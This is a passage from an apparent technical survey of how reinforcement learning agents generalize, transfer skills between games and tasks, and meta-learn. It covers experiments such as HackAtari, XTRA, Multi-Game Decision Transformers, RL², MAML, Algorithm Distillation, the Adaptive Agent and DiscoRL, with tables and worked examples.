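However, self-supervision barely improved results on new levels when agents trained on 10 levels, but improved them a lot when they trained on 100 or more. An agent that learns a single Atari game is closer to the 10-level case, so the techniques that raise its Atari 100k score may do little to help it handle changes. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied model-free and model-based methods in simulated control tasks and also found that agents generalized well once training was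 varied enough.

The gains mostly disappeared when the task changed. Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% at new ones. Adding screen reconstruction left these figures almost unchanged, at 97.8% and 25.0%. With 45 training tasks, success on new tasks was 17.7% without reconstruction and 18.5% with it. MuZero still beat Q-learning, whose success rate on new tasks was 6.8% after training on 10 tasks and 10.8% after training on 45, so having a model and searching with it helped.

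Low scores are unsurprising here because a frozen agent has little chance to discover what a new task rewards. Anand and colleagues also suspect that the model was accurate mainly for situations from the training tasks, which fits the theory of reward-free exploration.

There is little evidence on newer sample-efficient agents. The HackAtari and JAXtari experiments did not include Dreamer, EfficientZero or BBF, and DreamerV3's ProcGen result used an unlimited set of levels. The robot tests by Peng and colleagues are encouraging, but the Pong tests by Lu and colleagues are not. A simple and informative experiment would be to train DreamerV3 and BBF on the original games for two hours, then test them on the HackAtari versions alongside a slower-learning agent that scores the same on the originals.

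### What helps, and at what cost

Techniques that limit overfitting elsewhere in machine learning also help here. Farebrother and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, together with a penalty on large parameters. In the Freeway mode where DQN had scored 0.1, this raised its score to 4.4, still far below the 30 or so it reaches in the default mode. Dropout also generally slowed training, so in this case better generalization required more samples.

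Data augmentation randomly shifts, crops or recolours the screen during training, so the agent learns that these changes don't matter. Cobbe and colleagues found that it reduced overfitting in CoinRun, as did dropout and larger networks. Augmentation requires no extra play, but it protects only against changes the designer thought of. If the coin is always on the right, it doesn't stop the agent from learning to go right instead of seeking the coin.

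Training on extra levels is more reliable where a generator exists, and choosing which levels to practise can increase the benefit. But a generator can also produce levels that an agent can solve with a shortcut, as CoinRun's did.

Another approach changes how the agent describes what it sees. An agent given each object's position on the screen has to learn separately, for the top and the bottom of the screen, that a reward just to its right is worth fetching. Derstroff and colleagues instead gave positions relative to the player, so both situations look the same. With 40 million frames of training on each of 13 Atari games, this raised the IQM from 0.54 to 1.10. The loss on HackAtari changes fell from 30% to 4%, and the loss when the picture was shifted fell from 50% to almost nothing.

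The agents both learned faster and generalized better because anything they learned in one place applied everywhere. But the designers had to know which object to measure positions from. In a simple game of tag, an agent that measured from its own position made 22.4 catches per episode, while one that measured from an irrelevant moving object made 0.7. The Atari agents also read object positions directly from the console's memory, which a robot with a camera could not do.

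### Whether the tests are fair

All of these remedies give the agent information about what will stay the same, which it could not otherwise know. "Get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward in every CoinRun training level, and only the designers knew which one they meant. An agent also can't know in advance whether colour matters. In one of Kansky and colleagues' Breakout variants, some colours of brick earned a point and others lost one, so ignoring colour would have been a mistake. People assume that a red ball is still a ball because they have a lifetime of experience outside the game.

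Delfosse and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret, and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately. On that basis, the Breakout colour change is easier to interpret than Kangaroo without monkeys, because removing the monkeys removes the agent's main source of points.

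The objection is much weaker for CoinRun and ProcGen when the training and test levels come from the same generator. The agent has then seen examples of the kinds of variation it is tested on, yet it may still need thousands of levels to generalize. Even an excusable failure shows a lack of general competence, which requires coping with unexpected changes.

The stronger objection is that the agents were frozen, so they could not learn during the test. A person playing an Atari game for 15 minutes sees 54,000 frames, enough for 13,500 actions at the usual four frames per action. A frozen agent can keep missing a red ball throughout that time without changing its strategy, while an agent that could still learn might recover. With continued learning allowed, the experiment would become a test of transfer.

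## Experiments in carrying skill from familiar games to new ones

In a transfer experiment, researchers train an agent on one or more source games, then on a target game, and compare it with a control that learns the target game from scratch. Transfer is positive if the agent learns the target game faster than the control or ends up playing it better, and negative if it does worse.

### Measuring a head start

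An agent can learn a new game faster without playing it better in the end. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained one network on 13 Atari games and used it to initialize DQN agents on seven others. The table shows three of the seven, with the control's score before the arrow and the pretrained agent's after it.

| Target game | After 1 million frames | After 10 million frames | Ratio of average scores |
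|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 328 → 1,561 | 31,647 → 31,416 | 1.04 |
| Breakout | 1.2 → 18.4 | 259 → 311 | 1.58 |
| Robotank | 4.8 → 3.5 | 34.0 → 23.0 | 0.70 |

In Road Runner, the pretrained agent began with almost five times the control's score, but the control overtook it by 4 million frames, and the two were level at 10 million. Pretraining would therefore have appeared hugely beneficial in an experiment that stopped after 1 million frames, but not in one that recorded only the final scores. Transfer was positive throughout in Breakout and negative in Robotank.

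The last column averages ten readings, taken a million frames apart, and divides the pretrained agent's average by the control's. This approximates the transfer score that Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) used in *Progressive Neural Networks*:

transfer score = area under the pretrained agent's learning curve / area under the control's learning curve

The score depends on where the experiment stops, so it is best to look at the whole curve.

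None of these measures counts the experience from the source games. The Actor-Mimic network had trained on 4 million frames from each of 13 games, or 52 million in total, and it learned from expert agents that needed far more frames. This pretraining saved about 5 million frames on each of the three target games where it helped most. It reduces total play only if the same network can help with many new games.

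### From Actor-Mimic to Sonic

Parisotto and colleagues first trained a separate DQN expert on each source game. They converted each expert's value estimates into probabilities for the available actions, then trained a single student network to match those probabilities. For a new game, they removed the student's last layer and trained the rest as an ordinary DQN.

The source games included Pong, which probably explains the gains in Breakout and Video Pinball, since all three involve keeping a ball in play. Robotank was the only first-person 3D game. Training the student on the source games for too long also made transfer worse, which Parisotto and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

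Rusu and colleagues tried to keep old skills intact with progressive networks, which add a new column of layers for each game and freeze the earlier columns. The new column receives the outputs of the old ones as extra inputs and can learn to use or ignore them. The table gives median transfer scores for two-column networks and for ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps training all the old network's parameters.

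| Method | Altered versions of Pong | Different Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Progressive network | 1.69 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Progressive network with an untrained first column | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

Transfer was strong between versions of Pong and weak between different games. Progressive networks had positive transfer on 8 of 12 Atari target games and negative on 2. The control with an untrained column shows that some of the benefit in Pong and the mazes came from having a bigger network. Rusu and colleagues averaged only the best 3 of 25 runs, so typical runs may have behaved differently.

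In 2018 OpenAI ran a public competition on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, using a benchmark that Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gotta Learn Fast*. Entrants received a set of training levels, and the organizers tested their agents on custom levels they had not seen (OpenAI, *Retro Contest*). Agents could keep learning during the test, for a million steps per level.

According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest Results*, Rainbow scored 3,498 on the 11 final levels when it learned each one from scratch and 3,843 when it had first trained on the supplied levels. This 10% gain is small considering that Sonic runs, jumps and collects rings in much the same way on every level. The winning entry scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000 or so, but part of its lead may have come from changes to the algorithm instead of better transfer.

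### Which parts carry over

Rusu and colleagues measured how strongly a progressive network's actions depended on each layer of its old and new columns. When they flipped Pong from left to right, the network reused its old visual layers, which could still detect the ball and paddles, but had to relearn most of the layer that turned their positions into actions. When they shrank the picture to 75% of its size and shifted it, the network reused only the earliest visual layer.

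Across the Atari games, transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and learned none of its own. This may be because the old features were good enough for a mediocre policy, which left little pressure to learn better ones.

Model-based agents such as EfficientZero also have a dynamics network. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this network transfers to new games too. Its method, XTRA, trains a separate EfficientZero agent on recorded play from each source game, then trains one model to reproduce the values and policies of all these agents. That model is then trained for 100,000 steps on a new game.

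For each of ten target games, Xu and colleagues pretrained XTRA on four others of the same type. On average, it scored 36% higher than EfficientZero on the five shooting games and 11% higher on the five maze games, or 23% higher overall. It did worse than EfficientZero on two maze games, Amidar and Wizard of Wor. Pretraining on maze games gave no clear benefit on shooting games.

Xu and colleagues then transferred only some parts of the model to new shooting games and started the others from random values. Transferring the visual network alone helped slightly, mostly early on. Transferring both the visual and dynamics networks produced most of the gain. Adding the networks that predict values and actions made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that transferring the dynamics network helps more because dynamics are harder to learn from a few samples than visual features.

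This seems to conflict with the Pong experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which world models were too inaccurate to train a new policy even for the same game. But Lu and colleagues froze their models, while Xu and colleagues kept training XTRA's model on the new game. A model can be a useful starting point without being accurate enough to use unchanged. When Xu and colleagues froze only XTRA's visual network, it helped at first but eventually held the agent back.

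After pretraining on eight games with little in common, XTRA had a mean human-normalized score of 1.87 on five new games, compared with 1.29 for EfficientZero, but these means overstate its advantage. Krull alone accounts for about two thirds of the difference, and the medians were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.33.

### One model for dozens of tasks

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, pretrained a transformer on far more games, using 4.1 billion recorded steps from DQN agents playing 41 Atari games. The recordings include play from early in training, when the agents were still poor. The transformer uses recent screens to predict the total reward still to come, the next action and the next reward. During play, it selects a total that is high but plausible and then an action that fits it, so it can learn from bad play without imitating it.

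One set of parameters reached an interquartile mean (IQM) score of 1.26 across the 41 games, compared with 1.01 for the recorded play. Agents that specialized in one game still did better. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost.

"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" also held out five games and fine-tuned the pretrained model on 1% of the recorded data for each, about a million steps. The pretrained decision transformer did best on all five. However, the model trained from scratch used a different algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the algorithm. CQL itself did better with pretraining than without it, which is cleaner evidence that pretraining helped. Methods that had learned mainly to represent the screen transferred less well than the decision transformer, which fits XTRA's finding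 that vision alone is not enough. The fine-tuning data came from existing agents, so the model never had to explore the new games itself.

Kim studied world models with much less data, using 100,000 recorded steps from each of 26 Atari games. When each game had its own model, increasing the model's size from about 6 million to 300 million parameters had unpredictable effects. Predictions on unseen data improved in 12 games, worsened in six (including Breakout) and hardly changed in six others. In Pong and Qbert, predictions got worse and then better as size increased.

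Kim then trained a single transformer on all 26 games, in sizes up to 1.2 billion parameters. Once the joint model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger either improved its predictions in each game or left them about the same. The variety seems to discourage memorization. In a preliminary test with a fixed total of 100,000 steps, Kim replaced half of the data from Amidar with data from Assault. Predictions for Amidar then kept improving as the model grew to 48 layers, whereas those of a model trained on Amidar alone got sharply worse between 12 and 24 layers. Replacing half with data from Gopher helped much less, so the benefit depends on which games are combined.

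Although the joint model scaled more reliably, it made worse predictions than separate models of the same size in all four games that Kim compared. This negative transfer presumably occurred because the joint model had to divide its capacity among 26 games.

Kim also trained policies entirely inside world models. The policies reached a median score of 0.770, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert that collected the data scores 1. Each policy trained in the best separate model for its game, not in the joint model, so the result doesn't show that a single model of 26 games can train good policies.

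Kim's study also doesn't demonstrate learning from two hours of play, because it relied on an expert that had trained for much longer. The settings Kim lists would cap that training at about 100 million steps per game. The expert chose roughly 91% of the actions in the recordings, and the rest were random, so the world models saw late stages of games that a beginner would not reach in 100,000 steps. Kim also held out no games, so the study shows how games affect one another during joint training but not whether a joint model speeds up learning on a new one. Training on 25 games and then allowing a small amount of play on the 26th would test that.

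Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang tested this kind of transfer on simulated robots with TD-MPC2, an agent they introduced in 2023. It predicts rewards, values and compact representations of future states, and plans a few steps ahead. They trained one version with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks involving different bodies and controls. In a separate experiment, they pretrained a smaller version on 70 tasks and fine-tuned it on ten others. After 20,000 steps on a new task, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch.

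The same three researchers followed this in 2025 with Newt, a world model for 200 control tasks. Newt receives a written instruction for each task. It starts from demonstrations, then practises all the tasks in simulation, whereas TD-MPC2's multitask version had learned only from recordings. Newt adapted quickly to unseen tasks, but *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretrained world models of this kind still need thousands of steps or more on each new task.

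### Learning rules separately from playing well

An agent may score low on a new game because it hasn't learned the rules, or because it failed to explore, find the goal or plan. Onoda and colleagues designed a test called MechEval to separate learning the rules from everything else. It uses ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions.

MechEval covers 69 rules from 20 games, such as a tile that rotates any object placed on it. The world model receives a recording of a person playing. At each step, it predicts the next screen, receives the real one, and may then update its parameters. It never chooses an action, so every model receives the same events in the same order, and exploration and planning cannot affect the result. MechEval leaves out the rule for completing a level because it applies too rarely to measure.

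Overall accuracy would be misleading, because simply copying the previous screen gets 98.8% of its cells right. Onoda and colleagues therefore used the games' code to identify which cells each rule changes, and scored only those. Each time a rule takes effect counts as one exposure. With a_i as the accuracy after i earlier exposures, the average so far is

LCA@k = (a_0 + a_1 + … + a_k) / (k + 1)

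where LCA stands for learning curve area. A rule meets the criterion when this average reaches 70% and stays there. A model that fails completely on the first exposure and is perfect afterwards meets it at k = 3, where the average is 75%.

Their own model, WARC, is a vision transformer with 35 million parameters. They pretrained it on recordings of other ARC-AGI-3 games, then made 20 small updates to it after every step of the new game. WARC met the criterion for half of the 69 rules within 36 exposures and for 62% within 100, more than twice the share for any other type of model they tested. The table compares WARC with versions that each lack one ingredient.

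| Version | LCA@10 | LCA@100 | Rules that never met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and updated during play | 53.1% | 73.8% | 31.4% |
| Pretrained, then frozen | 17.5% | 18.4% | 95.7% |
| Updated during play, with no pretraining | 16.4% | 36.8% | 75.8% |

The versions in the first and last rows differ only in pretraining, so comparing them isolates the effect of transfer, which is large. Pretraining had taught the frozen version few of the new rules. The agent mostly carried over an ability to learn rules quickly, which a test of a frozen agent could not have detected.

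DreamerV3's scores stayed low even with the same pretraining games and the same number of updates per step, so frequent updating alone is not enough. This doesn't show that DreamerV3 is a poor world model in general, because Onoda and colleagues designed WARC for these coloured grids.

After training on one person's recording, WARC could predict some effects in unseen recordings of the same game. It did better with a familiar move in a new place than with a new direction or a new object. Learning one rule also helped little with another. When Onoda and colleagues removed every example of a rule from the updates, WARC predicted that rule barely better than the frozen version did.

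Knowing a game's rules helps an agent play but does not guarantee success. Onoda and colleagues added WARC to a simple program for exploring games, and the share of runs that completed the first level within 1,000 actions rose from 30% to 46%. With a perfect world model, the share was only 61%. The remaining failures must come from the program's exploration and planning, and from its inability to infer the goal.

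### What gets in the way

Games can interfere with each other when they share a network. Each game's gradient gives the direction to change the parameters to reduce that game's error, and these directions can conflict. Suppose the target game's gradient is (1, 0) and a source game's is (−0.8, 0.6). Their sum is (0.2, 0.6), so a small update makes only 20% as much progress on the target game as it would without the source game. Weighting the source game's gradient by 0.25 raises this to 80%.

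XTRA adjusts these weights automatically by periodically comparing gradient directions and giving less weight to source games whose gradients conflict with the target's. With all weights fixed at 1, its median improvement over EfficientZero fell from 25% to 4%, but its mean improvement rose to 38%, mostly because the score on Demon Attack more than tripled. Conflicting gradients are therefore an imperfect guide to which games will help.

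Catastrophic forgetting happens when learning a new task overwrites what a network learned before. It can erase the benefit of transfer, because an agent's first attempts at a new game produce poor data, and training on that data may push the parameters far from their useful starting point. XTRA counters this by continuing to train on the source games. Without this continued training, its mean improvement dropped from 23% to 4%.

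Replaying old data requires storing it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead slowed learning on the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, minimizes

loss on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

where θ_i is a parameter, θ_i* is its value after the old task, F_i estimates its importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With this method, one network learned several Atari games in sequence. Progressive networks avoid forgetting altogether by freezing old columns, but the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of games, and someone has to tell the network which game it is playing.

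A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, with a new pair of kinds for each task in a long series. Accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, even though the later tasks were no harder. Many units had stopped responding to any input, and the parameters had grown large, which makes further changes less effective. The same problem appeared in a simulated walking robot when the floor's friction kept changing.

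Continual backpropagation is meant to preserve a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning, by regularly resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2024 that combining weight decay with layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, also preserved plasticity well, including on Atari games.

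Protecting old knowledge can conflict with staying able to learn. Elastic weight consolidation restricts parameters that a new game might need to change, while large resets like those in BBF restore the network's ability to learn but erase much of its knowledge. BBF recovers by relearning from its recorded steps. An agent that used such resets in a new game without its old recordings would lose much of the knowledge it was supposed to transfer.

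## Experiments in learning how to learn

Onoda and colleagues' pretraining taught WARC few of the rules of the games it later played, but made it learn those rules much faster. In meta-learning, researchers train for that effect directly by giving an agent many tasks and rewarding it for how well it does on each one while still learning it.

The training has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on one task and improves over a few episodes. In the outer loop, a much slower algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters across many tasks so that the inner loop works better next time. Researchers then usually freeze the parameters and test the agent on new tasks from the same family, as *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes. Any improvement during the test must come from the inner loop.

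### A network whose memory does the learning

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) puts the inner loop inside a recurrent network. At each step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The network's memory carries over between episodes of the same task and is reset for each new task. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes total reward over all the episodes of a task, so exploring in one episode is worthwhile if it increases the reward in later episodes enough.

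A bandit, or slot machine with several levers, shows what this training produces. Suppose the left lever pays 1 point 60% of the time in every task. The right lever pays 90% of the time in half of the tasks and 10% of the time in the others. Let p be the probability that the right lever is the good kind, given the results so far. It then pays with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. The most an agent can expect from n pulls is

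V_n(p) = max( 0.6 + V_{n−1}(p), q + q · V_{n−1}(p₊) + (1 − q) · V_{n−1}(p₋) )

where the first option is pulling left, the second is pulling right, and p₊ and p₋ are the updated probabilities after a win and a loss. Starting from p = 0.5, Bayes' rule gives p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.1, so the right lever is worth 0.82 per pull after a win and 0.18 after a loss.

With one pull, the agent should choose left, since left yields 0.6 points on average and right yields 0.5. With two pulls, trying right first is barely better, at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.21 points against 1.20 for pulling left twice. With ten pulls, an agent that tries right once, then stays with right if it wins and switches to left if it loses, expects 6.89 points, while one that always pulls left expects 6.

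A policy that solves this equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more on average over this family of tasks. Bayes-adaptive methods treat the agent's belief as part of its situation in this way, but exact solutions are only practical for very small problems. RL² does not represent p explicitly. However, a network whose memory differs after a win and after a loss can earn 6.89 points instead of 6, so the outer loop favours parameters that make the memory record the result. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that maximizing reward over several episodes implicitly requires exploration.

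Duan and colleagues compared RL² with the Gittins index, a method that is Bayes-optimal when the pulls go on forever and later rewards count for less. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, RL² averaged 83.5 points, an approximate Gittins index 82.8 and random play 49.9. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 and the index 463.7. The same network performed as well as the index when trained to imitate it, so RL²'s lower score was due to the outer loop, not the network's capacity.

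A similar pattern appeared in random worlds with 10 states and 5 actions. Over 10 episodes, RL² beat every hand-designed algorithm in the comparison, but over 100 episodes several of them beat it. Ten episodes provide too little data to estimate the 140 unknown quantities that describe such a world, so an agent does better if it stops exploring early. RL² had also trained for exactly that time limit.

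### A starting point for fast gradient updates

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, keeps ordinary gradient updates in the inner loop. As *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* explains, it trains a model's initial parameters so that a few gradient steps on a little data from a new task give good results. With one step, the outer loop chooses the parameters θ that minimize

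Σ L_T( θ − α · ∇L_T(θ) )

where the sum runs over training tasks T, L_T is the loss on a task (in reinforcement learning, minus the expected reward) and α is the step size. The loss inside the sum is the loss after the update, so the starting point itself can perform badly.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, and two tasks, with losses θ²/2 and (θ − 10)²/20. With a step size of α = 1, one gradient step solves the first task from any starting point, because it subtracts exactly θ. On the second task, a step covers only a tenth of the distance to the solution at θ = 10. MAML therefore starts at θ = 10, which already solves the second task and is one step from solving the first. Ordinary training on both tasks at once would settle near θ = 0.9, where the combined loss is lower before any update, but one step from there still leaves the model far from solving the second task.

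MAML needs enough experience to estimate a gradient before it can adapt, whereas RL² can change its behaviour after a single reward. But a MAML agent can keep learning indefinitely through ordinary gradient updates, while an RL² agent can adapt only in the ways its memory learned during training.

### Imitating a learning process

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, turned meta-learning into a prediction problem. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved each learning history, from unskilled early episodes to skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the observations, actions and rewards of several earlier episodes. To predict well, the transformer has to learn how behaviour improves with experience. On a new task, it performs in-context reinforcement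 learning by choosing actions and adding the results to its context, the recent history it takes as input, without changing its parameters.

In one test, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9-by-9 grid, which allows 81² = 6,561 tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them, yet by trial and error it reached near-optimal performance on tasks that were mostly new to it. A control transformer trained only on expert play failed to explore or improve in most of the environments. Laskin and colleagues also found that near-optimal learning required a context covering two to four episodes.

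The transformer learned from fewer samples than the algorithm it had imitated. That algorithm pooled the experience of 100 parallel copies of the agent, but each saved history recorded only one copy, whose improvement also relied on the other 99. The transformer learned to improve at that rate without other copies. Laskin and colleagues got a similar speed-up from a single copy by keeping only every tenth episode of its history.

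Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, offer a mathematical description. For a history x, a perfectly trained transformer picks action a with probability

π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) · P(a | x, M)

where the sum runs over possible tasks M, P(M | x) is the probability of being in task M, and P(a | x, M) is how often the original algorithm would choose a there. If the transformer sees everything the original algorithm saw, the task adds nothing to the history and the formula reduces to plain imitation. The guess about the task matters when the history leaves something out, such as the other 99 copies' experience. In neither case does the transformer look for the best way to explore, as RL² does, so it can inherit the original algorithm's weaknesses.

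Forgetting is a practical problem because a transformer's context is limited. Ma and colleagues interrupted a bandit task halfway through with steps that earned no reward. A transformer with a short context lost its earlier results and had to explore again. Their version, which compresses old history into a small set of numbers, kept its knowledge through interruptions of 200 steps after training only on interruptions of 50. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out two other problems: collecting the data can take thousands of separate training runs, and a transformer may lose its ability to adapt as training continues.

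### Scaling across domains

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) extended Algorithm Distillation from toy tasks to several domains at once, though the agent had limited success on tasks outside its training set. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a transformer with 928 million parameters to predict what an expert would do, given a shuffled set of earlier steps from the same task. The training data contained 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in 10 domains, including robot arms, driving and heating control.

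The agent was tested on 46 tasks held out from training. In four domains, given a short record of expert play, it scored between 78% and 102% of the expert's level on the new tasks. With an empty context, it did about as well in 8 of the 10 domains but fell behind on new robot-arm and two-handed manipulation tasks, which are the clearest cases of a new kind of task.

High scores here only partly reflect learning during the test. On training tasks in four domains, the agent was close to expert level in its first episode, so it had little left to learn. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models still explore poorly. Their agent also has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls, so it can't work in an entirely new domain.

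### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) applies the RL² idea on a far larger scale. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that can generate over 10⁴⁰ tasks (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). The agent sees the world in first person and earns reward only while a goal is met, such as being near a certain object. Objects also interact according to rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Many tasks hide some of these rules, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can use up an object it needs. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA keeps its memory when the world resets for the next one.

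The researchers removed or replaced the main ingredients one at a time, mostly with one training run each:

- **Memory.** AdA uses a transformer that can look back over about 1,800 steps. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt, but it recovered most of the transformer's performance once it could also look up stored memories.
- **Curriculum.** Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. One filter kept tasks on which AdA's scores, compared with those of a policy that does nothing, suggested that there was something to learn. Another kept an archive of the tasks where AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible. Both worked far better than random sampling, and the archive worked best.
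- **Distillation.** For its first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had already trained. Without this help, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. With it, the larger one was clearly better.

Distillation helped even when the teacher and student were the same size and the total experience included the teacher's. Bauer and colleagues suspect that a network develops lasting flaws early in training and that a fresh student avoids them. BBF's resets address a similar problem.

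Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks, and the second trial brought an especially large gain. The researchers also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and people. Both improved over successive trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply, particularly in the first few. Because people reported lag in the game, the researchers also rescaled each group's results by its own best score. The comparison is therefore better evidence that AdA adapts as fast as people than that it plays as well as they do. One task that people could solve and AdA could not requires using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

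Larger models and longer memories both improved performance, most of all on the tasks where AdA was weakest and when it had more trials to adapt. Expanding the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also helped, especially for the larger of two models. Agents trained with up to 6 trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials, while agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept adapting through episodes of more than 30 minutes.

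Thirteen trials take less than nine minutes. Before it could learn that quickly, AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at 7.5 steps per second.

### Learning the update rule

DeepMind's DiscoRL uses meta-learning to learn the update rule, which determines how experience changes the agent's network. People write this rule in ordinary algorithms such as DQN, but in DiscoRL it is a second neural network, called the meta-network. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions to move towards. Some of these predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so meta-learning can determine how they are used.

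*disco rl*, a summary by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) of their paper in Nature, describes how they found the rule. They started with a random meta-network and a large population of agents, each learning in its own environment. They measured how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' later rewards, and adjusted it in the direction that increased those rewards. Some of the agents' predictions came to signal that large rewards were coming soon. The finished rule could train new agents from scratch.

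The researchers developed the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, where it reached an IQM of 13.86, above all earlier update rules, including MuZero's. This score is not comparable with the Atari 100k results because the agents played for 200 million frames per game. Since the rule was developed on Atari, tests on unseen environments are better evidence of its generality. Oh and colleagues applied Disco57 to ProcGen and to DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, then added both to the training environments to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods across these benchmarks, and it improved as the researchers added more varied training environments.

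Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 specialized processor cores 60 hours, and that Disco57 needed about 34.2 billion steps. Gaspard also ran a small outside test on six tasks, with five agents per method and 4 million steps each. Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest but lost on the other four, including Breakout, where it scored 1.6 and DQN scored 9.2. The agents had small networks and read the console's memory instead of the screen, conditions very different from those in which DiscoRL was discovered, so the test mainly shows that the rule's advantage depends on the setting. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the further open question of how well the rule works when a teammate is also learning.

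Gaspard also tried to discover a rule using 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks instead of human designers. After 225 million steps, the new rule beat its untrained version on all six human-designed tasks but did worse on each than DQN, a rule that people had written a decade earlier. Practice on artificial tasks can therefore improve learning on real games.

### Language models

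Language models can already learn from examples in their context, so researchers have tried giving them rewards there too. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) tests a simple method in which the model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and tries again with all its earlier attempts and rewards in context. Its answers improved over repeated attempts. Earlier work of this kind had mostly been limited to bandits and simulated environments. Nobody had trained the model specifically to learn this way, so its training on text takes the place of the outer loop.

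LaMer, which Yulun Jiang and colleagues introduced in late 2025, trains a language model with an outer loop like RL²'s. The model is trained on the total reward from several attempts at the same task, and it writes notes to itself between attempts. On Sokoban, Minesweeper and a shopping website, LaMer worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each attempt separately and so gives the model little reason to explore.

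### When meta-training pays for itself

Suppose meta-training costs 10 billion steps and reduces each new task from 10 million steps to 10,000. The number of new tasks needed to recover the cost is

N = 10,000,000,000 / (10,000,000 − 10,000) ≈ 1,001

If AdA's training saves about 10 million steps on each new task, it takes about 10,000 tasks to save as many steps as the 100 billion used in training. For fewer tasks, learning each one from scratch takes less total experience.

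The calculation assumes that every step takes the same resources. If the new tasks involve a physical robot, and one real step takes as many resources as 1,000 simulated ones, then 10 billion steps of simulated meta-training are equivalent to 10 million real steps, and the first new task saves almost that many. This only works if the simulation resembles the real tasks closely enough for the ability to carry over.

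### How different the new tasks can be

Researchers also use Meta-World, the robot-arm tasks on which MuZero generalized poorly, to test meta-learning. In its ML10 and ML45 tests, as *Meta-World+* (2025) explains, agents train on 10 or 45 tasks and then face five new ones. The original *Meta-World* (2019) reported these success rates, including results for PEARL, a method that infers a compact description of each task from recent experience:

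| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, new tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

RL² was far better than MAML on the training tasks but had almost no advantage on new ones. The figures are also on the high side, because they use the highest success rate each method reached on each task. Later methods are not clearly better than the older ones. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) compared seven methods on ML10, and RL² had the best average rank at opening a drawer, while MAML came second at closing a door.

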